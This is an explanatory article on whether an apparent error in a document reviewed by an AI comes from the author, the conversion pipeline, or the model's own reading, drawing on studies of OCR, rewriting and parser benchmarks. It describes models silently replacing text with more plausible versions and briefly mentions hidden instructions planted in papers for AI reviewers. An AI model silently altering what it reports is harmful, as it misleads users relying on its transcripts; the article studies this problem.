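# When text looks wrong: should an AI blame the source or its own reading?

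## Where a fault can enter between the author and the model

People often ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to point out mistakes in contracts, invoices, scientific papers and medical records. The model almost never receives a document as its author left it, because software first converts the file and sometimes shortens it. A number that looks wrong may therefore be wrong in the original document, or the software may have introduced the error, and what the model should report depends on which happened.

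Suppose a model is reviewing a supply contract. The price schedule has three line items, of €4,200, €1,850 and €960, which add up to €7,010. The total underneath reads €7,910. Four things could have happened:

1. Source error: the author typed the wrong total. The source is the text as its author left it, before any software or model handled it.
2. Pipeline damage: the contract had a fourth line, €900 for delivery, and the conversion software dropped it. The pipeline is all the software between the source and the model.
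3. Misreading: the model received a clear image of "7,010" and took the first zero for a nine.
4. Mistaken expectation: nothing is wrong. Clause 6 adds a fixed fee of €900 to the total, and the model assumed that a total always equals the sum of the lines above it.

Wherever the error entered, the model ends up with three items and a total that differs from their sum by €900. Only an error in the source gives the client a reason to ask the supplier for a correction.

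In real documents, too, an apparent error can come from the source, from its conversion to text, or from the model's own expectations. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker on OpenAI's GPT-5, ran it over 2,500 published AI papers and reviewed 316 of its findings by hand. They confirmed 263 as real mistakes. In one of these, a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the dataset has about 0.3 million. In one false alarm, a paper correctly stated that an estimate improves with the sample size n at a rate of 1/√n, but the pipeline lost the root sign and the checker flagged 1/n as an error. In another, a paper explicitly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported that Z was not one, probably because the literature usually gives that letter another meaning. Bianchi and colleagues do not break down the 53 false alarms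 by cause, though they call non-standard notation and faulty text recognition the typical ones.

We can count a fault as pipeline damage if it was already in the text the reviewing model received, and as a misreading if the reviewing model introduced it. If one model transcribes a scan and a second reviews the transcript, the first model's transcription error is therefore pipeline damage for the second. The distinction matters because rereading can correct a misreading but can't repair damaged text. It can be hard to tell which kind of fault occurred. In another of the false alarms, a paper used indentation to show which "if" an "else" belonged to, and the checker matched the "else" to the wrong "if". Bianchi and colleagues class this as a text recognition error, but a model that had received the indentation intact could have made the same mistake.

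### The route of a page

The supplier's clerk writes the contract in a word processor. The file holds information that doesn't show on paper. The total may be a formula that adds up the column, and the file records that the prices form a table. Exporting the contract to PDF keeps the look of the page but discards much of the rest, because a PDF is essentially a set of instructions for drawing characters and lines at given positions. The formula is lost, and the model can't tell that there was one, because a computed total and a typed one look the same on the page.

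An exported PDF usually also has a text layer, which stores the page's characters in machine-readable form so that a person can search the document or copy text from it. If the clerk prints, signs and scans the contract, the new PDF holds only a picture of each page. Some scanning software then runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters, and adds the result as a text layer. This layer contains the software's guesses at the characters, stored in the same place in the file as the clerk's original text would be.

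Next, software extracts plain text from the file or page image. If there is a text layer, the software copies the characters and works out their order; otherwise, it needs OCR. Extraction does serious damage to layout and pictures. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that gives researchers feedback on papers in progress. The system converts each paper to markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. Because this removes most of the visual information, the system also renders the pages as images and passes them to a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts both images and text. Some losses can be noticed from the text alone. For example, a reference to "Figure 3" when there is no figure suggests that something is missing. But a formula that has lost a root sign is still well formed, so it doesn't show that anything is missing.

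A long document may not reach the model whole, because a model can hold only a limited number of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* said in June 2026 that the service gave the model the first 110,000 tokens of a single long document and put the rest in a search index, from which the model could fetch passages. A search for a contract's total might return the page with the total but not the page with half of the items. Spreadsheets can lose their lower rows. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for developers, the company's interface reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. If a ledger has 1,400 rows and its grand total is on a separate sheet, the visible rows will add up to less than the total, and the total will look wrong unless the summary mentions the missing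 400 rows.

What remains of the document reaches the model as tokens or as pieces of an image. Cutting text into tokens loses no characters, but the model handles chunks of words and numbers without direct access to single letters and digits. Images do lose detail. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and the system shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits. Under those limits, a contract page scanned at 300 dots per inch, or about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, would reach recent Claude models at roughly two thirds of its original width and height, and older ones at a little over a third. A decimal point in ten-point type is about four pixels across in the scan and would be less than two at the smaller of those sizes. Claude receives no metadata with the image, so it has no record of the original size. The developer can ask in advance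 for an error message instead of the silent reduction.

The last place a fault can enter is the model's own reading. Every language model has a language prior, an expectation of what a text will say, learned from its training text. This prior helps on a blurred page, but it can also override clear print. Lee, Ak and colleagues point out in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) that a VLM given an image of the typo "prbolem" will often return "problem". They rank general-purpose VLMs as having the strongest prior, followed by VLMs tuned for OCR, and then traditional OCR programs, which have essentially none. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of OCR on editions of ancient Greek, draws the same contrast between a reader that copies the shapes on the page even when they spell nonsense and one that repairs unlikely strings into real words. The repair leaves the model no sign of an error, because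 the resulting text looks more correct than the page.

### A model often cannot tell which route its text took

Two people can give the same PDF to the same model and have it work from different material. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the usual route, in which the system turns each page into an image, extracts the page's text and supplies both. Through the Converse API, one of the interfaces by which developers reach Claude on Amazon's cloud, Claude receives only the text unless the developer has switched on citations, a setting whose name doesn't indicate that it also controls the page images. A three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text alone, compared with 7,000 when the images are included. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses both the text and visual elements of PDFs up to 100 pages long, but processes longer files entirely as text. One extra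 page of appendix could therefore prevent Claude from seeing any of the charts, stamps and handwritten corrections in a contract.

What the model receives also depends on the file format. OpenAI gives the model both text and page images from a PDF but only text from a Word file, so the model can't see a chart if the clerk sends the Word original instead of a PDF export. The level of detail in the page images depends on a setting that defaults to low for older models and high from GPT-5.6 onwards. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* says that the system may leave out images embedded in a PDF saved to a project, and recommends attaching the PDF directly to the chat.

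These arrangements also change quickly. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* in June 2026, only ChatGPT Enterprise could read images in PDFs, and all other plans still discarded them. By December, the company's help page described the feature without this restriction. In 2025, Gemini worked from page images alone, but according to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini 3 models now also receive the text embedded in the PDF. What a model learned in training about its own file handling is therefore likely to be out of date by the time someone uploads a file.

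If a model receives page images with the text, it can compare the two, and a disagreement suggests a fault in the pipeline. If it receives only text, it can detect that it has no images but has little way of finding out why. The file may have been too long, the citations setting may have been off, or the document may never have contained a picture. The model also cannot be sure whether the clerk typed the characters or an OCR program produced them, unless it recognises typical damage.

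The route by which a paper reaches a model can change the review a good deal. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) gave five models 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them and named the critical error. Each model reviewed the papers once as PDFs and once as LaTeX, the typesetting code many scientists write in, which preserves formulas exactly. The same PDFs averaged 4,678 input tokens per paper for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16,594 for OpenAI's o3 and 43,357 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a sign that the three companies prepared them very differently. Claude reported no problem in 64.9% of the PDFs. It found the named error in 11.0% of the PDFs and 24.1% of the LaTeX versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with LaTeX (36.3%) than with PDFs (39.2%), probably because the LaTeX versions lacked the figures. Zhang and Abernethy leave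 open whether Claude's trouble lay in the preparation of the PDFs or in the model's understanding of them. All five models are well over a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but documentation from 2026 still describes routes that differ as much as these did.

### False accusation and false self-blame

A model can misjudge the cause of an error in two ways. A false accusation blames the source for an error that came from the pipeline or the model. False self-blame attributes a real error in the source to the pipeline or the model's own reading.

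A false accusation can harm the author. In the contract case, the client writes to the supplier about an overcharge of €900 that does not exist. The accusation can also be more serious. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that searches papers for hidden instructions to AI reviewers, a form of cheating that the organisers of the machine learning conference ICML had reported finding in accepted papers. The tool flagged three of the 3,257 papers in the ICML 2025 set, all of them wrongly. In two, OCR had misread non-English characters, and in the third, a block of very small print. That is a false alarm rate of only about 0.09% per paper, but anyone who had acted on the flags without opening the files would have accused three sets of innocent authors of misconduct. Checking the files also takes time. Bianchi and colleagues sorted out 53 false alarms from only 60 papers, nearly one per paper.

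When a model wrongly blames its own reading, the people who rely on the document bear the consequences. The client signs and pays €900 too much. The dataset figure was overstated by a factor of 100, an error that a lost decimal point could also produce, so a model that strongly suspected its own pipeline could easily have explained it away and kept quiet. In another paper from the same study, the checker objected that a step in a derivation had no mathematical justification. A model might naturally blame an odd-looking formula on bad OCR, but the objection was correct, and the flaw invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

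False self-blame is also much harder to detect, because no one complains about an error that the model noticed and dismissed. An author who is falsely accused of an error can open the file and refute the accusation. Bianchi and colleagues had to plant 90 errors in papers of their own to measure what their checker missed, and it found 60% of them on average. Their system included a second model that discarded doubtful findings, so the system may have noticed some of the planted errors and then discarded them. The percentage does not separate those from the errors that it never noticed.

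## How a model's own reading hides or changes errors

In the contract example, the model created an error by misreading €7,010 as €7,910. A misreading can also hide an error. If the supplier really typed €7,910, a model that expects totals to add up may read €7,010 and fail to flag the overcharge. This is called rewriting. The model replaces the text on the page with something more plausible without saying so. How often it happens depends a great deal on whether the model receives the document as typed text or as an image.

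### Typed text

A model that receives the word "invoice" as a single token, one numbered entry in its vocabulary, can spell it only by recalling the spelling from its training text. This recall can fail, and in 2024 ChatGPT became well known for counting two r's in "strawberry". Writing the word out letter by letter helps because each letter then becomes a separate token.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described an extreme case in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models wrote "distribute". The string was the username of a prolific Reddit poster. It had its own token, probably because it was common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but it seems to have been so rare in the training text that the models learned almost nothing about it. OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4 splits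 the name into ordinary pieces, so GPT-4 doesn't have this particular fault.

An ordinary misspelling in typed text, by contrast, stays in the model's input. The vocabulary is unlikely to contain "prbolem", so the model receives several unusual tokens instead of the usual one for "problem". It can generally still work out the meaning. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Cao and colleagues that language models recover scrambled words about as well as people do. A model may therefore miss the typo at first, but it can find it on a second look.

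Current models also copy typed errors faithfully. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, gave ten open-weight VLMs typed equations, half of them false, such as 37 × 9 = 533 (the product is 333), and told them to copy each one exactly. No model corrected more than 0.7% of the false equations, and five corrected none. The task is easy because the model only has to repeat the tokens it was given, without knowing what is inside them. The models did much worse with handwritten versions of the same equations.

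### Misspelt words on a clean page

With an image, the model has to identify the characters itself, so its expectations can interfere more. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called FaithC4 to measure this effect. They took 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered the result in clear 9-point print. They scrambled the characters within words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replaced them at random ("xkpmewqi"), or replaced them with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"). They did not scramble the Chinese pages, because Chinese has no spaces to mark where words end. The altered text was the correct answer, so restoring "standard" counted as an error.

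They ran 15 systems on these pages and on unaltered copies, and compared word error rates (WER), the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the correct text. On the English pages, the alterations raised the WER of traditional OCR programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. The rise was between 0.1 and 3.4 points for VLMs tuned for OCR and reached 6.9 points for the worst general-purpose VLM, InternVL3.5-4B. But the WER of Google's Gemini-3-Flash, also a general-purpose VLM, rose by no more than 0.23 points, so a strong language prior evidently does not have to make a model much worse at reading altered text.

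Lee and colleagues' tables only loosely support their claim that the three types of system rank in the same order in all three languages. In Chinese, the alterations did not lower the score of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B, while LightOnOCR-2-1B, a model tuned for OCR, lost up to 3.5 points. In Korean, the traditional program Tesseract lost 3.6 points under random replacement. Its word error rate was 40% even on unaltered Korean pages, so it was a poor choice even where the alterations barely changed its score.

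A higher WER does not show that a system rewrote anything, because it may simply have misread the strange words. Lee and colleagues therefore sorted the errors on scrambled English words by type and counted an error as rewriting if the system had output the original word. By this count, rewriting made up 59% of the errors of olmOCR-2-7B and 27% of those of Qwen3.5-4B. The paper's prose treats these figures as shares of all the altered words, but the table gives shares of the errors, and most systems made few errors. Multiplying each share by the system's error rate gives a rough estimate of how many scrambled words it rewrote:

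| System | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that were rewriting | Scrambled words it rewrote (estimate) | Error rate on unaltered words: clean page → scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% | 0.7% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% | 0.4% → 2.2% |
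| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% | 0.4% → 2.9% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% | 0.4% → 3.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% | 1.3% → 7.9% |

The larger effect was extra errors on unaltered words. An average English page had about 600 words, of which about 44 were scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B restored about one scrambled word every two pages, but it made about 16 errors per page on the unaltered words, compared with two on a clean page. Its error rate on unaltered words rose 7.3-fold, the most for any general-purpose VLM, and olmOCR-2-7B's rose about ninefold.

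Lee and colleagues suspect a shared mechanism, because the models that rewrite more also tend to make more errors elsewhere on the page. They did not sort the errors on unaltered words by type, so the models may have rewritten these words, misread them or skipped them. In any case, once a reviewer knows that one misspelling on a page is the author's, the next oddity in the model's transcript of that page is more likely than usual to be the model's error.

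Larger models read clean pages better but are not clearly more faithful to damaged ones. In the Qwen3.5 family, the WER on clean English pages fell from 0.39% for the smallest model to 0.17% for the largest, with 27 billion parameters. Scrambling raised the largest model's WER by 1.44 points, about the same as for the 4-billion-parameter version (1.48). In an earlier, English-only version of the study, Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-235B. It made fewer errors than the 4-billion-parameter version, but a larger share of them looked like correct text. When it failed on a word with look-alike letters in a scientific paper, it output the original word 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the smaller model.

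### Whether the model had read the text correctly

A model that rewrites a word may never have identified the altered letters, or it may have identified them and then replaced them. Checking with a more pointed question can recover the true text only if the model can read it.

Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input in 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model for that word alone. At every fourth layer and the last one, they measured how much attention the model gave to the highlighted part of the image. They also compared these layers' outputs for the altered word with their outputs for the original, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

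When the word was scrambled, attention to it rose to 2.14 times the normal level at layer 4 and 1.93 times at layer 32, with a dip in between. The outputs for the original and altered words were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. At the last layer, their similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alike letters and 0.32 for random letters. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of the look-alike cases, but never when the letters were random. Almost all the scrambled words it restored were in the quarter with the highest similarity at the last layer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but does not act on it, and that it rewrites the word when its internal representation of it has barely changed.

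There is too little data to support that conclusion. The model rewrote only 20 scrambled words, 19 of them in the top quarter. That quarter contained about 102 words, so the model rewrote fewer than one in five of the words with a close representation. The rise in attention is an average over all the scrambled words, most of which the model did not rewrite. Attention was lowest in the quarter with the 19 rewritten words, so we can't tell whether the model paid more attention to the words it went on to rewrite.

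The finding about similarity is also partly circular. The last layer's output determines the next token, so if the model is about to answer "problem" to both "problem" and "prbolem", the two outputs will tend to be alike. The rewriting may therefore cause the similarity, rather than the reverse. The task also differed from transcription. The model read only 69% of the scrambled words exactly when asked for one highlighted word, compared with about 96% when it transcribed whole pages. In about 4% of cases it gave an unrelated answer, usually a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "keto" for "health" on a page about keto diets.

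*When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025), an older study of signs and labels in photographs, did find a link between attention and misreading. Models shown an edited sign that read "MMOTEL" answered "MOTEL". Within a model, the layers with more attention on the text had a weaker bias towards the wrong word. The researchers then mixed a little of the output of the layer with the most attention on the text into the last layer. On their test of 1,730 images, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8, compared with 96.8 for people. The study compared layers, though, so it doesn't show that closer attention to a particular word prevents a model from rewriting it.

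The handwriting experiments by Kawakatsu and Ishiyama give much better evidence. They assembled false equations from recorded pen strokes, so they knew for certain what each digit was. If a model transcribed 37 × 9 = 533 as 37 × 9 = 333, they called this a repair. A model that reads handwriting badly will sometimes turn a 5 into a 3 by accident, so they calculated how many repairs to expect from each model's ordinary confusions. Let C[w, v] be the probability that the model reads a written digit w as v. If it misreads a false equation, the probability that it happens to arrive at the true one is

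q = ∏ C[wᵢ, tᵢ] / (1 − ∏ C[wᵢ, wᵢ]),

where wᵢ is the written digit at position i and tᵢ is the digit in the true equation. The numerator is the probability that independent slips produce exactly the true equation, and the denominator is the probability of at least one slip. Suppose a model misreads something in 10% of equations and hits on the true equation by accident in 0.5%. Then q is 0.05, and 100 misread equations should include about five repairs.

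In 9,000 readings of false equations, the ten open-weight models made 431 repairs, compared with about 42 expected from their ordinary confusions. Nine of the ten passed a test that required clear evidence of at least twice the expected number. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs in 900 readings (4.0 expected) and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 (1.6 expected). GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 (2.9 expected), too few to be conclusive. Four programs trained only to recognise handwritten mathematics made three repairs in 1,600 readings, about as many as expected by chance.

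In many of these cases, the model could read the digit. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also showed the models the same digits without the operator and the equals sign, so there was no arithmetic to be right or wrong. For 218 of the 431 repairs, the model read the digit as written in all three of these trials. In another experiment, they asked the models to give the digit at one position and then the whole equation in a single reply. In up to 13.7% of the replies, where the arithmetic favoured a different digit, the model reported the written digit and then changed it in the equation. The reverse happened in at most 1.4%.

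They also weakened the effect by preventing two of the models from attending to the handwritten numbers before the equals sign while writing what came after it. On images where the arithmetic favoured another digit, repairs fell from 29.7% to 7.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 20.7% to 2.7% for Gemma-4-12B. The models were evidently using the sum to decide what the digit should be.

These experiments partly support the claim that models notice errors but do not act on them, since a model can read a character correctly and still write a different one. They don't show whether the model notices the error, because none of them asked a model if the sum was wrong, and a model can identify a 5 without detecting that it makes the equation false.

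These repairs are harder to catch than other misreadings because the repaired equation is correct, so an arithmetic check on the transcript won't flag it. They may also be more common outside the laboratory. The ten open-weight models transcribed 232 photographed worked solutions on paper, each with one wrong number. They replaced it with the correct number in 7% to 32% of readings, depending on the model. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama could not calculate a chance level for these pages. As a rough comparison, the models wrote a different number that was as far from the written one as the correct number was three times in total.

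### Text that gives the model little to go on

A model relies more on which text is likely when it has less visual information. DeepSeek-OCR is designed to compress a page into as few as 64 visual tokens. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced the text of 112 English pages with random letters. DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% to 20% in its most compressed mode, from 95% to 42% in the next, and from 98% to 62% in the one after that. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general-purpose VLM, dropped from 99% to 57%, while the traditional program PaddleOCR-v5 dropped only from 94% to 90%.

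This result does not prove, as Liang and colleagues claim, that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from guessing. Random letters contain far more information than English words of the same length, so they are harder to encode in a small number of visual tokens. And in the example they print, the model turned the random letters into different gibberish rather than real words.

In a milder but more informative experiment from the same study, the researchers swapped ordinary words for absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published". The model's score fell by 11 points in the most compressed mode, 4 in the next and less than 1 in the least compressed. In one answer, the model changed "rebound" to "rebroadcast", which suited the topic better. Nonsense sentences did little harm when the image had enough detail, which is a reason to worry about services that shrink a page before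 the model reads it.

Real documents also contain strings that no one can guess from context, such as the product code B0CNSR37BD. Lee and colleagues tested how well AI systems extract product codes from 150 compliance documents, using the F1 score, which falls when a system misses codes or gets them wrong. VLMs that read the page images directly had a median score of 69%, while systems that ran OCR first and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 94%. The comparison favours the two-step systems because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far larger than the VLMs that worked alone, though one of those VLMs, Qwen3.5-4B, also scored 94%.

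*Reading or Guessing?*, a study of old printed books in Greek and Arabic, shows that a fluent wrong word is not necessarily a guess. Its first result matches the others: altering the letters hurt every VLM more than either traditional program, by 13 to 42 points in Greek compared with 3 to 6. Changing the order of the words hurt the VLMs by at most 1.7 points in either language, so unfamiliar words caused them much more trouble than unfamiliar sentences.

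The researchers then ran three of the models with and without the image to measure how much it contributed to each token. In Greek, the image contributed less to olmOCR-2-7B's whole-word substitutions than to its small letter confusions, as one would expect if the model were guessing the words. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to whole-word substitutions than to letter confusions. Its wrong words were real words, but they depended on the page, so they may have come from misjudging the shapes. The difference in the third model was too small to interpret. In Arabic, the results for all three suggested guessing. The same kind of error can therefore have different causes in different models, and even in one model when it reads different scripts.

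Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *PAR* that VLMs also rely less on the image as their output gets longer, and describe the result as "reciting" familiar text instead of reading it. This fits the handwriting experiments, in which models read a single digit correctly but changed it when they wrote out the equation. If this holds generally, a model's reading of the bottom of a long page deserves more suspicion than its reading of the top. Their remedy, which needs no training, perturbs the model's information about each token's position to shift attention back to the image. It reduced character errors by 12%.

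### Good scores and invented names

Total error counts can hide all this. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 OCR programs and VLMs on 175 typewritten pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The comparison used the character error rate (CER), which is like WER but counts characters. The VLM Qwen 3.6 was the most accurate, with a median CER of 1.7% when its reasoning mode was on. The best traditional program, DocTR, had a median CER of 5.7%.

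Yet the VLMs made changes that a historian would find much harder to spot. They added names to lists of people and replaced some people and countries with others, mostly where the print was clear. One wrong name on a page barely changes the CER, but in an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, it can implicate someone who wasn't involved. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but no counts, so we can't tell from their study how common they are.

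They also found that the corrections were inconsistent. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", despite instructions to preserve the spelling. A surviving typo therefore doesn't show that a transcript is faithful, since the model may have corrected another typo in the line above. DocTR misread letters but did not correct spellings, so its errors were more likely to look like errors.

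### Telling the model to copy exactly

Some rewriting may be a fair response to a vague request. A person who asks for the text of a page may well prefer to have the typos fixed. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether a model should correct misspellings or reproduce them, and FaithC4's standard prompt didn't specify which to do.

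In a separate test, Lee and colleagues warned two models that the page might contain typos and scrambled words, and told them not to correct anything. With this instruction, scrambling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's WER by 1.07 points instead of 2.04, but its WER on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the instruction would reduce total errors only if more than about two pages in five were as damaged as the scrambled ones. Someone looking for errors in the source might still use it, since a hidden error does more harm than an extra false alarm that a second look can clear up.

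The instruction may not be what raised the WER on clean pages, however. When the researchers kept it and switched on the model's thinking mode, the WER returned to 0.29%, even though the model produced no thinking. The instruction's benefit is also uncertain. In the main experiment, scrambling raised the same model's WER by 3.31 points with the standard prompt, and the unexplained gap between 3.31 and 2.04 is larger than the effect of the instruction. The second model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved less, from 1.48 to 1.04 points.

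The handwriting experiments support the same conclusion with more models. An instruction to transcribe exactly what is written, even if the equation is wrong, reduced repairs in all ten open-weight models, but six still made clearly more repairs than their confusions predicted. Cutting out each symbol and showing it alone reduced repairs further because the models could no longer use the arithmetic. But it also removed the context that helps with unclear handwriting, and the share of correct equations that the models transcribed exactly fell by at least 24 points. The expectation that hides errors also helps models read messy pages, and Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found no remedy that suppressed repairs in more than one model without losing accuracy.

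Extra reasoning hasn't solved the problem either. Qwen3.8-27B made about 11 times as many repairs as expected with its thinking mode on, and 9 times as many with it off. At their default settings, the stronger commercial models that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested also read false equations less accurately than true ones. Claude Opus 5.5 transcribed 94.3% of the true equations exactly but 83.4% of the false ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 94.1% and 86.1%. Repairs account for little of this gap, since they made up only about 1% of each model's readings of false equations.

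## How extraction and OCR put errors into correct documents

A model can read every character it receives correctly and still blame the author for an error the extraction software introduced. If the conversion dropped the €900 delivery line from the contract, the remaining prices will fall short of the total. But extraction software and authors tend to make different kinds of mistakes, so the form of an error often suggests where it came from.

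Several of the examples below come from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces PureDocBench, a benchmark for document parsers. These programs turn the image of a page into text with its tables and formulas marked up. Many current parsers are vision-language models (VLMs), so they may cause some of the pipeline damage by rewriting the text.

### Damage that looks like damage

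Typesetting programs often join pairs of letters such as "fi" and "fl" into a single shape, called a ligature. If the extraction software can't convert the shape back into letters, it may leave them out, and "final specification" becomes "nal speci cation". The regular pattern suggests an extraction error, because an author wouldn't omit every "fi" in a document and nothing else.

Words that run over the end of a line cause a similar problem. The word "delivery", split across two lines, may come out as "deliv- ery". Software that deletes every hyphen at the end of a line repairs this word but damages others. If the sentence "Both directors re-signed in May" breaks after "re-", it becomes "Both directors resigned in May", which shows no sign of damage.

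Sometimes the whole text layer is wrong. A PDF can contain a font's shapes without recording which characters they stand for. The page looks perfect on screen, but extraction software may output the shapes' internal numbers as if they were character codes. In one common case, every code is 29 too low, so "Total price" becomes "7RWDO SULFH" and the digits become invisible control characters. This is clearly not a typing error, but a model could still report that the contract leaves the price blank, because the text it received has no number after those words.

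### Damage that looks like an author's mistake

Other kinds of damage leave a text that reads normally but means something else. Conversion to plain text often removes superscript formatting, so a resistance of 10⁶ ohms becomes 106 ohms. If a contract had footnote mark 3 after a price of €960, the price could become €9603. A square root sign can also vanish, leaving only the expression under it.

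Parsers also misread symbols. In PureDocBench, Nanonets-OCR2 turned a subscript t in an actuarial formula into division by t, and FD-RL read the thickness labels "δ3–δ50" as "53-550". On a page of code, a parser dropped the dot in "nn.BatchNorm2d", so a reviewer of the transcript would find a name that doesn't exist.

Changed digits are harder to notice. GLM-OCR changed the total on a bill of lading, a shipping document, from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00. It copied the amount in words correctly, so the two amounts matched in the document but not in the transcript. A contract reviewer looks for this kind of discrepancy. Other parsers changed a timeout from 30,000 to 300,000 milliseconds and a museum's conversion rate from 26% to 20%. All three page images were clean and sharp.

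A parser may also copy a number correctly but put it in the wrong place. On a page that listed skills on separate cards, one parser gave Prototyping a score of 90, which belonged to the neighbouring card for Visual Design, instead of 92. On a warped copy of a price quotation, another parser listed 20% of the payment as due on delivery of the hardware, when the quotation said 40% on delivery and 20% on acceptance of the project. A search for the wrong number won't expose this kind of error, because the number does appear in the document.

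If the software merges two columns, it reads straight across the gap between them. Suppose the left column of a contract says "The supplier shall replace / damaged goods within 30 days" and the right column says "The buyer shall pay / each invoice within 14 days" (slashes mark line breaks). The merged text begins "The supplier shall replace The buyer shall pay". Long passages of merged text are obviously nonsense, but a short one can happen to be grammatical.

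Losing indentation can change the logic of a text even if every word is extracted correctly. Suppose a clause lets the buyer cancel if (a) the goods are late or (b) the goods are damaged, and a final line requires ten days' notice. That requirement covers both cases if the line starts at the left margin, but only damaged goods if it is indented under (b). Without the indentation, a reviewer can't tell from the text which the author meant, and may report that the clause is ambiguous or that it contradicts another one.

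A parser's omissions can also look like an author's carelessness. HunyuanOCR left the total of $3,845.00 out of a table in a medical bill and widened the cell before it, so the row had no obvious gap and the bill seemed to have no total. Another parser's transcript stopped in the middle of a mathematical proof and omitted the next section, which made the proof look unfinished.

It is not always safe for a model to treat a value as confirmed because it appears twice in a transcript. GLM-OCR printed an address twice when it appeared only once on the page, and changed the postcode from 65926 to 65262 both times.

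### The slips authors make

Authors are more likely to update a number in one place and forget another, or to refer to the wrong figure, than to mistake a δ for a 5. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from papers that GPT-5 received as LaTeX, so PDF extraction can't have caused the errors. One paper captioned its fourth figure as a comparison of speed but later cited it as evidence about the size of the training data. In another, the table lacked promised results on a test called HellaSwag. The models also found that a draft of the study itself gave the size of a test set as 375 documents in one passage and 420 in another, because the larger number included a second collection.

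Bianchi and colleagues confirmed a similar slip in a robotics paper, which gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. These errors concern what the author meant to say, and the conflicting statements may be many pages apart. Extraction errors more often result from the page's appearance or layout: a character is mistaken for one that looks like it, a value is taken from the next cell, or a very small mark is missed.

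The two kinds of error overlap, however. The draft by Lovering and colleagues also had "msrp" instead of "msrb" in a web domain, the kind of single-letter error that OCR produces. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed that a proof lacked the absolute value bars around a factor and had an equals sign where it needed "less than or equal to". Software could easily lose such small marks, but here the authors had left them out.

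A results table in one of the LaTeX papers contains an error that looks even more like an extraction error. GPT-5 objected that an F1 score of 63.66 was higher than both the precision (43.24) and the recall (48.07), which is impossible because F1 is a kind of average of the two. The row makes sense if 48.07 moves two places to the right, into the first column for the next dataset. The F1 scores recalculated for both datasets then match the printed values to within 0.1. If the model had received a PDF, a value in the wrong column would have been a good reason to suspect the extraction, but here the values were already in the wrong order in the paper's LaTeX source.

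### How well current parsers do

PureDocBench has 1,475 pages. Language models generated them as web pages, so the researchers could derive the correct text from their code. Each page comes in three versions: a clean image, a copy with simulated damage such as photocopying or uneven lighting, and a real recapture, such as a phone photograph of a printout or a compressed screenshot. The researchers compared 58 parsers and general-purpose vision-language models released up to September 2026.

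The overall score is the average of three marks out of 100, for text, formulas and tables. GLM-5.3-Flash scored highest across the three versions, with 79.7, and the mean for all 58 systems was 63.8. The best score on clean pages was 87.2, by TeleOCR, and the best on recaptured pages was 75.7, by Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, systems scored 3.3 points lower on pages with simulated damage than on clean pages, and 11.6 points lower on recaptured pages. General-purpose VLMs lost 9.3 points on recaptured pages, while specialised parsers that work in several stages lost 14.2, which fits the earlier finding that expectations help with unclear print.

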